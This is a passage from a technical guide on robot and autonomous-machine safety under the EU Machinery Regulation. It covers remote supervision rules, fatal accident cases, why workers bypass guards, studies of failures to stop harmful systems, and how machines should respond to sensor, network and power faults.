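Section 1.6.3 of the Regulation requires a means of isolating the machine from all its energy sources, so the arm needs isolators for both its compressed air and its electricity. If the person working on the machine cannot check that the energy is still off, the isolator must be lockable. Some circuits may stay connected, for instance to hold a box in the gripper, but only with special steps to keep people safe.

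A mobile robot carries its own battery, so switching off the charging station does not make the robot safe. The Regulation requires an easily reached device for disconnecting the battery. But locking out one robot does not stop the other eleven from driving into the same aisle.

### What a remote supervisor may do

The 2006 machinery directive assumed that a moving machine had a driver, who rode on it, walked beside it or guided it by remote control. The new Regulation adds the supervisor, a person responsible for overseeing an autonomous mobile machine. The supervisor monitors the machine remotely, but not permanently, through a device that can receive alerts and give limited orders. The Regulation calls this the "supervisory function".

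Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, these conditions also apply to stopping, so a supervisor whose camera failed would lose the ability to stop the machine when it was most needed. That can hardly be the intention, because section 1.2.2 keeps stop controls available whichever control position is in use. A sensible design applies the conditions to starting and moving, and always lets the supervisor stop the machine.

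The three orders do not include raising the speed limit, ignoring the scanner or releasing an emergency stop. On a narrow reading, a remote operator is therefore not allowed to release an emergency stop, although a manufacturer might argue that doing so is part of starting the robot. The narrow reading is safer because the person who pressed the button may still be beside the robot.

Section 3.3 adds rules for the remote controls. Each control unit must clearly identify the machine it controls and affect only that machine and the intended functions. Otherwise, an operator with a dozen identical robots could easily mean to restart the one with a clear path and restart another instead. The section also requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders. If the supervisor orders a start and the scanner detects a person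 in the way, the robot must stay where it is.

### A conflict in aisle 4

A technician has to replace a bent bracket in aisle 4 and will be lying on the floor, partly under a rack, for twenty minutes. Robot 7 is about to receive an order to take a pallet to the far end of the aisle.

The safeguards depend on the type of area. Where trained people and automated vehicles share the floor, as in this warehouse, DGUV relies largely on each vehicle to detect people, and a stationary vehicle must not move off towards an obstacle. The requirements are stricter in areas that people do not normally enter. When somebody has to go in, the vehicles there go into a safe standby mode, after which they may move only individually, at reduced speed and under manual control. Somebody must cancel this maintenance mode by hand from outside, after everyone has left and the entrances are closed. The warehouse uses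 the stricter procedure for this job because a scanner might miss a person under a rack.

1. **The technician closes the aisle.** A key switch at the entrance puts the aisle into maintenance mode, and the technician takes the key. Any robots in the aisle stop, and a barrier keeps the others out. The technician's choice of mode overrides automatic operation.
2. **The fleet server sends robot 7 into the aisle.** The robot accepts the order, drives to the barrier and stops there. The closure wins over the order.
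3. **The remote supervisor tries to restart the robot.** An alert reports that robot 7 has been standing still for five minutes. The camera shows what looks like an empty aisle, because the technician is under the rack. The supervisor presses start, but a start command does not change the mode, so the closure wins again.
4. **The technician presses the robot's emergency stop.** On the way out to fetch a tool, the technician finds robot 7 at the barrier and wants to be certain that it will not move. From now on, no start command from the server or the supervisor has any effect until somebody releases the button.
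5. **The technician reopens the aisle.** After checking that nobody is left inside, the technician turns the key from outside, releases the button and resets the robot. None of this sends the robot anywhere. It only allows the fleet server's next order to take effect.

Suppose the technician expects the job to take two minutes and so leaves the aisle open. In step 2, only the robot's scanner can then stop the robot. If the robot stops for the toolbox and the supervisor tries to restart it, the supervisory function should block the restart unless there is a view of the working area. But the function can check only that a picture is arriving, not whether the picture leaves somebody out. The restart may go through, and the technician would again depend on the scanner. DGUV lists a person lying down among the obstacles to expect, so a site should test its robots with a dummy on the floor before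 relying on their scanners in this way.

### One supervisor for many machines

DGUV already requires central monitoring, with a means of shutting vehicles down, for all but the simplest vehicles, which follow a fixed lane. It is less clear how much a site should rely on the person monitoring, and how many machines that person can handle.

Remote supervision lets one person cover the night shift at several warehouses that could not each afford a supervisor. The remote supervisor can clear a blockage without walking among moving loads, and can follow the whole fleet, including machines that a worker on the floor cannot see coming around a corner.

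However, the supervisor is too slow to prevent a collision. Suppose the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the supervisor needs 1 second to react and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot travels 1.8 metres before it receives the command. It then needs another 1.08 metres to stop, as in the earlier example, for a total of 2.88 metres. This is one reason the robot has to perform its own safety functions.

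Attention is also limited. Suppose each of the dozen robots needs help once every two hours and each case takes five minutes. The supervisor then deals with six cases an hour and is busy half the time. If the calls come at random, the chance that at least one more arrives while the supervisor is dealing with a case is

*1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 39%*

because 0.5 calls arrive on average in five minutes. With twice as many robots, the cases would fill the whole hour and the queue would keep growing. In practice calls bunch together, since a spill or a network fault affects several robots at once.

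The Regulation requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration and to avoid overloading operators with information. Watching twelve live video feeds would demand that concentration and overload the supervisor. The alternative is for the robots to alert the supervisor when something happens, and section 3.2.4 requires alerts for unforeseen or dangerous situations. But a robot can raise an alert only about something it has detected. If its scanner misses the technician under the rack, the supervisor gets no alert. Supervision by alert therefore helps when a robot is stuck or cannot determine what to do, but much less when it has failed to detect a person.

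de Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, proposes a way to take this into account at the design stage. The research concerns off-road machines, such as those used in mining and forestry. The method assesses how well the machine perceives a hazard and how well it can respond compared with a human's reaction time, and then assigns one of five levels of controllability. This should prevent a designer from counting on a supervisor to catch something that neither the machine nor the supervisor would notice in time. de Koning acknowledges that the method's effectiveness is an open question, and also calls for research into how long-term supervision affects people's well-being.

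A remote supervisor is best suited to decisions that can wait a minute, such as whether to move a stopped robot away from a fire exit or whom to send to inspect it. If the camera does not cover every place where a person could be, somebody on site should confirm that the area is clear before the robot restarts.

### When the supervisory function is inactive

Section 3.2.4 ends by requiring that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. Nobody has to watch the machine all the time, because the Regulation defines the surveillance as non-permanent. But the Regulation does not define "active", which could mean that the equipment is switched on, that the link to the machine works, or that somebody is on duty to answer an alert.

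The rule is useful because designers cannot foresee every hazard. Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, quotes an ISO definition according to which the safety of a driverless truck does not depend on an operator. If that is true of a particular robot, losing the supervisor does not make it more dangerous in the situations its designers foresaw, and stopping the whole fleet then could block aisles for no benefit. But if a pipe bursts at night in an empty warehouse, the supervisor may be the only person who can stop the robots from driving through the water. The case for the rule is weaker during the day, when workers with stop buttons provide some of the same protection.

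The rule is also hard to reconcile with the VDA interface described earlier, under which a robot that loses its connection drives on to the last point the server has released. If the supervisory function uses the same wireless link, the robot makes that drive without supervision. Even with a working connection, the robot may report its condition only every 30 seconds, enough time to travel 36 metres at 1.2 metres per second. A manufacturer could make the robot stop soon after the link fails, though Section 3.2.4 sets no time limit, or give the supervisory function its own link.

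The section requires a supervisory function only "where relevant", so it is unclear which machines need one. CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, describes the function as a possibility, while de Koning reads the Regulation as making it mandatory for high-risk machinery. CEMA's reading could perversely let a manufacturer avoid the rule about stopping when the function is inactive by leaving the function out.

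Manufacturers have little time to wait for an answer, since the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission's explanatory notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in November 2026. The notes will not be binding either. The minutes of the Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) record that such guidance can offer examples and best practice, but that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The cautious choice for a warehouse robot is to include a supervisory function and to stop the robot when no supervisor can reach it. Driving clear of a doorway before stopping may be safest, but under a strict reading of the rule the robot is still operating while it does so.

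## Why do people still get hurt where stops and guards exist?

Most injuries from industrial robots happen when someone goes inside the fence to fix a production problem. The stops and guards described so far protect people well if they stay outside the fence or shut the machine down properly before entering. A jammed box or a dirty sensor gives people a reason to enter without a proper shutdown, sometimes several times a shift.

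### What the accident records show

Injury statistics have no standard code for robots, according to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a page by NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety. Researchers therefore search written accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) applies this method to the national census of fatal work injuries, and *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) applies it to insurance claims. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) uses severe-injury reports submitted to OSHA, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses Korean government statistics and accident investigations.

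| Study | Place and period | Cases | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 24 during maintenance; 34 with stationary robots, 7 with mobile ones |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 43% in maintenance, 46% in operation, 11% in installation or preparation |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | 54 with stationary robots, 23 with mobile ones |
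| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims, 85% of them minor | 87% with stationary robots, 6% with mobile ones |

Layne's records describe the task in 17 of the 24 maintenance deaths. In 12 of those 17, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The Korean figure of 46% "in operation" appears consistent with this pattern, because Lee and colleagues explain that these people were doing something out of the ordinary, such as removing foreign matter without properly stopping the robot.

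Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of the 19 American deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. We would expect this rise if robots take over the routine work and people approach them mainly when they fail. But the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so maintenance may simply be mentioned more often in later records.

Deaths stayed at fewer than two a year while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. The risk from each robot has probably fallen, though counts alone cannot show the risk per hour spent near one.

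The counts are uncertain. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne kept only cases where a manual check confirmed that a robot was involved, which may explain part of the difference. The three American studies separate stationary from mobile robots and cover mainly accidents with stationary ones, so they are a weaker guide to warehouses full of mobile robots.

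### A forklift that restarted by itself

In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died at a water bottling plant in Washington State. The plant used driverless forklifts to move pallets. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm. It started again as soon as the obstacle was gone, unless somebody had pressed the emergency stop, which required a manual reset.

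Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the death of a worker under a laser guided forklift. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off an alarm. The state's investigators believe the man reached under the raised forks to remove a strip. He was probably bending or kneeling where the sensors could not detect him. When he pulled the plastic away, the forklift resumed its task and the forks came down on him. A colleague pressed the emergency stop, but the man already had fatal injuries. The investigators based this account on preliminary data.

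The protective stop worked, but its sensor field did not cover the space under the forks. Once the plastic was gone from the field, the forklift restarted with the man under the forks. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a set of slides on the case from the online safety library eLCOSH, shows an emergency stop button and a pull rope on each side of the forklift, within the man's reach. But he would have had to use one while the forklift was standing still, and few people think of a stationary machine as an emergency.

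The forklift lacked a safety boundary on restarting. After the accident, the company trained workers to press the emergency stop first and to cut the plastic away with a long-handled tool. The tool is the better measure because it keeps people out from under the forks even if they forget the button. The investigators recommended training, written procedures and spot checks, none of which changes the automatic restart. The forklift could instead have stayed stopped after detecting anything near its raised forks, until somebody reset it from a place where they could see underneath. The European rule on automatic restarts, which did not apply in Washington, permits them only where no hazardous situation results.

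### A robot cell that nobody locked off

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, had worked for about three months at a car parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in a robot cell at the factory. Several employees, including two supervisors, went in to find the fault, according to OSHRC, the commission that reviews US workplace safety citations. Nobody had locked off the power. One of the machines started, and a robot arm struck Elsea, who died of her injuries.

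The factory had a written lockout procedure and a gate interlock, a switch that disables the robots while the gate is open, but the procedure was often ignored. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did not object. Supervisors did the same on two other occasions. The company, Joon LLC, pleaded guilty to a willful violation. The court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine, the statutory maximum, and $1 million to the estate of Elsea, the worker who died. The company also has to pay $1.3 million in penalties, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023).

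SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a short notice on a workplace safety website, describes the death of an 18-year-old in December 2024. The worker was cleaning a sensor inside a robot enclosure when a coworker reset the machine from the control panel. A personal padlock on the isolating switch would have prevented the restart. The gate interlock could not replace the padlock, because a colleague who does not know that anyone is inside can close the gate and press reset. People bypassed the padlock requirement so routinely that a new employee could hardly have known it was a safety boundary.

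Accounts of a third death suggest different safeguards. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in a robot cell in Ionia, Michigan, in July 2015. CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reported that, according to state inspectors, a lockout device could have halted the machine. Her husband's lawsuit, which Courthouse News covered, alleges that a robot entered her section from a neighbouring one and took her by surprise. If that is right, locking off only the machinery in front of her would not have been enough. A wall between the sections, or a fixed limit on the robot's reach, could have protected her without her having to act.

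### Why people defeat safeguards

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. That category describes the last step before the injury but does not explain why somebody took it. It would apply to everyone in the Alabama cell, including the supervisors. Lee and colleagues also examined three risk assessments of robot work in Korea and found that none considered operators' personal or psychological traits. One lists 27 hazards, all mechanical, electrical or ergonomic.

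Saving time is the most obvious motive for taking shortcuts. Suppose a full lockout takes four minutes and clearing the fault takes one. If the stacking arm in the example warehouse stops twelve times in a shift, following the procedure takes an hour, while skipping the lockout takes only 12 minutes. A supervisor with a delivery target will notice the 48 minutes lost to lockouts every day.

The danger is much harder to notice. Suppose the arm starts with somebody inside once in every 100,000 unprotected entries. A worker who goes in twelve times a shift, 220 shifts a year, makes 2,640 entries a year and could expect one such start in about 38 years. Nearly every worker therefore concludes from experience that the shortcut is safe, yet a company with a hundred such workers could expect more than two such starts a year.

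Safety controls that are hard to reach add to the problem. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached underneath an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. False stops also contribute. At the bottling plant, the alarm was so often caused by a strip of plastic that workers had good reason to treat it as a cleaning job.

It is hard to say how common bypassing is. *Winning the Safety Play* (Gavin, 2026), an article from an American association of equipment makers, reports that users of off-road equipment frequently bypass or override safety systems when under pressure to produce. Mel Torrie, who heads a company that makes autonomous vehicles, says in the article that farms deliberately disable safety systems every year. These reports are useful because they come from people who know the industry, but they contain no figures and do not cover factories.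 Accident records do not show how common bypassing is either, because they include a defeated guard only if somebody got hurt.

### Making a safeguard hard to bypass

Barriers may not stop people who intend to get past them. After a die-casting robot killed its operator in Michigan in 1984, CDC (1985) judged that the robot's barrier was probably less effective against deliberate than unintentional entry.

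Section 1.4.1 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation addresses deliberate entry by requiring that guards and protective devices "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". The rule doesn't require bypass to be impossible, since no manufacturer could promise that against a determined technician with tools. Guards must also allow essential work, such as changing tools and maintenance. They should limit access to the place where the work is done, if possible without anyone removing the guard or disabling the protective device.

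The second duty matters at least as much as the first, because making a guard harder to defeat doesn't reduce people's reason to defeat it if it still blocks a job they do every hour.

Several other sections of the Regulation make bypassing harder. A fixed guard must require tools to open or remove, and where possible it must not stay in place without its fixings, so that a technician cannot prop it up without the screws. Where a person could reach the arm before it stops, the gate needs a lock that holds until the danger is over. A coded gate switch also makes bypassing harder because it responds only to its own counterpart on the gate, whereas anyone with a spare magnet can fool a simple magnetic switch.

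Other sections reduce the motive for taking shortcuts. Adjustment and maintenance points must be outside the danger zone, unless this is technically impossible. Where a blockage is likely despite precautions, the manufacturer must, when appropriate, supply the devices and tools for clearing it safely. The long-handled cutter that the bottling company introduced after the death is one such tool. The machine must also need as little intervention as possible. For the stacking arm, a designer could mount the box sensor where somebody can wipe it from outside the fence, and choose one that tolerates more dust. If the arm then stops twice a shift instead of twelve times, two full lockouts take ten minutes in total, less than the twelve shortcuts took.

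Torrie suggests adding steps before a user can skip a safety alert. This may work for an alert that is rare and usually right. If most alerts are false, the extra steps add to the lost time that made people skip the alerts, so the false alerts should be fixed first.

### How reliance on automation delays a response

People also come to rely on protection that works. When a mobile robot has stopped for someone a thousand times, they have little reason to watch it the next time. Looking away is usually harmless, but it becomes dangerous when the scanner fails, because the person has to recognise the failure before they can respond.

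The robot in the earlier examples travels at 1.2 metres per second and normally begins to stop 1.5 metres from a person. Suppose a worker is watching it with a hand on a stop button. Until the robot reaches the 1.5-metre mark, it behaves exactly as it always does. If the worker realises at that very moment that it is not braking and takes 0.7 seconds to press the button, the robot has 0.66 metres left. It travels another 0.36 metres before the brakes act. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, its speed on reaching the worker is

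*v = √(1.2² − 2 × 1 × 0.30) ≈ 0.92 m/s*

or about three-quarters of full speed. A worker who distrusted the robot and pressed the button at 3 metres would have stopped it with more than 1.9 metres to spare. Confidence in the scanner uses up the time in which the button could have worked, even for someone who is paying full attention.

Lack of practice can delay the release of a trapped worker after the impact. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* describes how the Michigan robot pinned its operator against a steel pole, installed to restrict the arm's movement, and then stalled while still pressing on his chest. Stopping a robot does not necessarily free someone it has pinned. Somebody has to know how to move the arm back or release its brakes, and a worker who last did this in a training course five years ago will be slow. Regular practice can help with the release, but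 it cannot make anyone react fast enough to make up for the failed scanner.

The number of injuries that come from over-reliance is uncertain. Investigators can establish that nobody pressed a stop button, but they can rarely tell what the people nearby were watching or expecting.

### How often does anything stop a harmful AI system?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines failures to stop across AI as a whole. Perez, a law professor, took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded each case separately under fixed instructions, recording what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez set rules for settling disagreements and decided the hard cases personally. After Perez removed cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm,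 1,213 remained.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80%. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist, usually because nobody had the legal authority to impose one. For physical harms, the usual reason was instead a lack of technology, which accounted for 51 of the 64 cases without an existing stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 and resumed its patrol once the path was clear.

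The cases are mostly about deepfakes, misinformation and similar problems, and are not a sample of factory accidents. Only nine of the 51 physical cases involved robots, while 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or bad medical advice. The finding fits the Washington forklift, which had no means of detecting a man under its forks, but not the Alabama cell, where people did not use the available means of isolation.

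The 80% is also not the rate at which stops fail. If a scanner prevents 99 collisions and misses one, only the collision is likely to reach a public database. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models that coded the cases agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and five needed correcting. There is no agreement figure for the division between missing technology and missing authority.

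### Is a person the last safeguard?

Torrie argues that autonomy will succeed only where companies treat human insight as essential. The best argument for this is that designers cannot foresee everything. A person can recognise a trapped colleague in a situation no sensor was built to detect. On this view, designers should put stop buttons within everyone's reach, keep trained people on the floor and have them practise.

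The opposing view is that a machine should protect people without anyone having to decide to act, because people often act too late or not at all. It should do this through detection, separation and stops that stay in force until somebody has checked the area. A designer who accepts this view would calculate the remaining risk as if the machine had no emergency stop.

An accident that Perez describes gives some support to both. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. A marked stop button was right there, and pressing it early on might have saved him, which is a good argument for having the button and for teaching people to use it. But nobody used it, although it required no expertise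 or permission.

The faster a machine can hurt someone, the less its design should rely on people to stop it. A robot with a failed scanner covers its last 1.5 metres in 1.25 seconds, so a stop button is nearly useless for preventing the first impact. The button is much more useful if the robot has trapped somebody or is about to move again, as the forklift in Washington did. Designers should first make the machine acceptably safe on the assumption that nobody will press the button, and then fit one anyway.

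If driverless forklifts needed a manual reset every time they stopped for an obstacle, workers would soon be clearing dozens of stops a shift, and some would find a way to disable the sensors. Manual reset is best kept for places where a person can be present without the sensors detecting them, such as the space under raised forks.

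## What should a machine do when a sensor, network or power supply fails?

A worker can press a stop button only after noticing a danger, and a scanner that has stopped detecting people looks much like a working one. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how the machine will respond automatically to a failure. They have four main options.

| Response | What must still work | When it suits |
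|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Brakes that act without power | Wherever a stationary machine endangers nobody |
| Continue with restrictions | A reliable measurement of the remaining ability, and a controller that enforces the lower limit | After a partial fault of known size |
| Move to a safe place, then stop | Steering, brakes, position and detection of people for the whole trip | Where a stopped machine would block an exit or a rescue route |
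| Continue on a redundant system | A second system without the first one's weaknesses | Where even a short interruption is dangerous |

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte et al., 2021) defines terms for how road vehicle systems respond to faults. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a defined safe state. A fail-degraded system keeps working below its normal performance, and a fail-operational one keeps working as specified. A system that cannot maintain a safe state after a fault is fail-unsafe. The terms apply to a system under particular faults, so the same robot can be fail-degraded when its scanner is dusty and fail-safe when the scanner stops working.

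Stopping at once is the usual choice because it requires so few parts to keep working. Springs can apply the brakes when the power fails, even if every onboard computer has crashed. But the machine stops wherever it is, perhaps in front of a fire door.

Driving to a parking bay first would avoid this, but the robot would need nearly all its abilities for the whole trip. A robot that has lost its only means of detecting people cannot make the trip safely.

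Standards for automated cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle reaches after such a manoeuvre. One draft ISO standard treats this as a safe state, while another ISO document distinguishes the two. Stolte and colleagues also distinguish them, because the remaining risk may still be too high. For example, a car that has stopped in a motorway lane is safer than one driving without working sensors, but it is still not safe.

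Redundancy costs the most because it means buying, maintaining and testing a second system that may never be needed. It also protects less than it seems to if both computers run the same software, because one bug can crash both. Most warehouse robots can do without it, but machines that fall over or drop something when they stop may need it.

### How a machine detects its own faults

A watchdog timer, like the one that monitors the radio link, can also detect a frozen computer. The program has to reset the timer in every cycle, or a separate circuit switches the outputs off. A timely reset proves that the program is running, but not that its results are right. A camera can send the same picture for hours without triggering a simple watchdog, so each picture also needs a number or a time stamp.

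Comparing redundant channels detects wrong values. If one wheel sensor measures 1.5 metres per second and a second one on the same wheel measures 0.9, at least one is wrong. With only two channels, the robot cannot determine which, so it should stop. With three, it can take a majority vote. But if dust covers all three sensors, they may give the same wrong value.

Plausibility checks compare a measurement with what is physically possible, or with a different kind of measurement. If a robot's estimated position jumps 3 metres in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 30 metres per second, so the estimate must be wrong. If the wheels turn but the laser scanner's view of the racking stays the same, the wheels are probably slipping. The stacking arm needs a similar check on its gripper because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a gripper can close without grasping an object securely. A pressure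 sensor in a vacuum gripper, or a scale in the wrist, can provide evidence of a secure grasp.

A machine-learning model can perform badly even when all the hardware works. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of road accidents in which automated vehicles had 5.25 times the accident rate of human drivers at dawn and dusk. Changing light probably made obstacles harder to detect.

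The researchers built a separate monitor for an automated parcel van and evaluated it in a laboratory and on a test track. It checks two things:

- **Is the way clear?** The monitor calculates a zone around the van from its speed and wheel angle. If the laser sensor returns more than a set number of points from inside this zone, the monitor assumes there is an obstacle.
- **Is the camera usable?** The monitor measures the sharpness of the picture, which falls if a leaf covers the lens or the light is poor.

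If either check fails, the van drops from full autonomy to limited autonomy, remote driving or an emergency stop. The monitor is useful because both checks are much simpler than the driving software they supervise. But a sharp picture does not guarantee that the software will recognise the person in it, and the collision requirement covers only stationary obstacles. Remote driving also needs a fast connection, which Aniculaesei and colleagues assume is available, so it cannot help when the network fails.

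Another approach is to measure results. Suppose the stacking arm normally grips 99% of boxes securely, so about two grips fail in a batch of 200. If the arm switches to a simpler program after seven failures in a batch, chance alone will trigger the switch in fewer than one batch in 200. If the success rate drops to 95%, nearly nine batches in ten will trigger it. This is a sound way to notice a model getting worse, but it takes 200 boxes, so it cannot protect somebody standing next to the arm now.

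### Why a silent fault is worse than a loud one

Somebody will repair a fault that stops the machine or sets off an alarm, but a silent fault in a protective function goes unnoticed until that protection is needed.

The harm a silent fault can do depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a robot meets 100 people a day and its scanner stops detecting them at a random moment. If staff test the scanner every morning, the fault lasts half a day on average, and the robot meets about 50 people without protection. With a weekly test, it meets about 350. If the scanner tests itself four times a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels less than 40 centimetres before it detects the fault. The European Union requires machines to let users test the safety functions where applicable, but automatic tests shorten the dangerous period far more than manual tests do.

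In November 2026, a warning system at a German hotel failed silently. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, an automatic dosing system at the Phantasialand resort pumped too much chlorine into a pool. A separate system should have sent a warning by email, but the message did not arrive because Microsoft's email service was down. Fifteen guests were injured, and four of them needed hospital treatment. *Warnung per Mail* (Rundschau Online, 2026), a regional newspaper report, also attributes the injuries to the missing warnings.

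The outage removed the warning but did not cause the overdose. Because the system sent emails only when there was a problem, nobody could tell that the warnings had stopped working. A regular message confirming normal operation would have exposed the failure, provided that something raised an alarm when the message stopped coming. A chlorine sensor wired to the pump would be better still, because it could stop the dosing without any network.

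The same email outage hit governments from Australia to the United States and disrupted airline communications, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026). Wilkins reports that Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" in a July update, so this fault too had gone unnoticed for months.

If a warehouse reports robot faults only by email or on a cloud dashboard, a network failure can leave people near the robot unwarned. The Machinery Regulation requires a sound or light signal where a fault in an unsupervised machine may endanger people, and a lamp and horn on the robot itself can give that signal even when the network is down.

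### A speed limit for a dusty scanner

Continuing with restrictions makes sense only if somebody can calculate the restriction. Suppose the warehouse has carried out a new risk assessment and now runs its mobile robots at 1.5 metres per second. Using the formula from the start, with 0.3 seconds before the brakes act and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a robot needs this distance to stop:

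*d = vt + v²/2a = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/2 = 0.45 + 1.125 = 1.575 m*

Dust then settles on the scanner's window, and the scanner reliably detects a person only within 0.8 metres. If the robot keeps its speed, it covers 0.45 metres before it begins to brake and still hits a person standing in its path at about 1.24 metres per second. To find the highest speed at which it can stop in time, we set the stopping distance equal to the sensing range *D* and solve for *v*:

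*v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD) = −0.3 + √(0.09 + 1.6) = 1.0 m/s*

Cutting the robot's speed by a third therefore makes up for losing the outer part of the scanner's range. The safety controller has to keep the robot at or below 1.0 metre per second.

The limit changes with the load and the floor. If the total weight rises by a third and the brakes exert the same force, the deceleration falls to 0.75 metres per second squared. On a wet floor, tyre grip may limit the deceleration instead of brake force. If only the drive wheels brake, they carry a third of the weight, and the friction coefficient has dropped to 0.15, the deceleration can be at most 0.15 × 9.81 / 3, or about 0.5 metres per second squared. Extra load then makes little difference if the drive wheels still carry a third of the weight, because grip increases with weight.

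| Condition | Deceleration | Stopping distance from 1.5 m/s | Highest speed with 0.8 m of sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load, dry floor | 1.0 m/s² | 1.58 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Total weight one third higher | 0.75 m/s² | 1.95 m | 0.89 m/s |
| Wet floor | 0.5 m/s² | 2.70 m | 0.75 m/s |

Section 3.3.3 of the Regulation's Annex III requires safe braking under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions that the manufacturer allows for. A manufacturer can meet this by calculating every limit for the worst permitted case, which makes the robots slow on most days. Or the robot can weigh its load and adjust its speed, but the scale then becomes part of a safety function and must be as reliable as the rest of it. Measuring how slippery a floor is before braking on it is much harder. A site that cannot keep its floors dry should use the wet-floor limit throughout.

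Like the stop zone in the earlier example, these speeds protect only a person standing still. A robot that can sense only 0.8 metres ahead would have to slow to about 0.16 metres per second to stop before meeting somebody walking towards it. In an aisle that people use, it would be more sensible for the robot to stop and call somebody to wipe the scanner.

The calculation also assumes that the robot has measured the 0.8 metres correctly. It might measure this distance by checking how far away it can still detect reflectors at known positions. If it can determine only that the scanner is dirty, and not how far the scanner still works, it has no sound basis for choosing a lower speed and should stop.

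### What the law requires when power or network fails

In section 1.2.6 of Annex III, the European Union requires that no interruption, fluctuation or restoration of the power supply or communication network connection lead to a hazardous situation. Besides the unexpected starts and falling loads mentioned earlier, the section forbids dangerous parameter changes and anything that obstructs stopping. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.

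The rule about parameters is easy to overlook. Suppose the dusty robot is driving at its reduced limit of 1.0 metre per second when a loose battery contact restarts its computer. If the computer loads its standard settings, the limit returns to 1.5 metres per second even though the scanner is still dirty. The robot should either store the restriction where a restart cannot erase it, or start in its most restricted mode and check its sensors before going faster.

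When a building loses power, the arm stops, but the mobile robots have batteries and can keep driving while the lights go out and the wireless access points shut down. A laser scanner still works in the dark, but an ordinary camera may produce a black picture. Designers who test each failure separately can miss the combined effect of losing the network, the lighting and usable camera images at once.

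Section 3.3.3 is stricter for remote-controlled machinery. The machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Under the Regulation, the manufacturer chooses that time. If an office worker is steering a robot at 1.5 metres per second and the robot waits half a second for a missing signal, it travels 0.75 metres before it begins its normal stop, and about 2.3 metres in total. This is a good reason to drive slowly by remote control, since at 0.5 metres per second the total would be only 0.525 metres.

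This rule does not allow a last trip to a parking bay. But it applies to machines that a person drives from a distance, and a robot that chooses its own movements under orders from a fleet server is not clearly one of them. The rule would apply to that robot whenever someone steers it remotely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) uses the terms fail-safe and fail-degraded to define a failed connection between a remotely driven vehicle and its operator. It also specifies that whatever initiates the minimal risk condition must be capable of doing so. The remote operator cannot initiate it after the connection breaks, so the vehicle has to stop itself.

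### A lost connection, step by step

Suppose the wireless network in the example warehouse fails at two o'clock, while robot 7 is carrying a pallet towards aisle 4. The following must keep working on board:

- detection of people, and the brakes;
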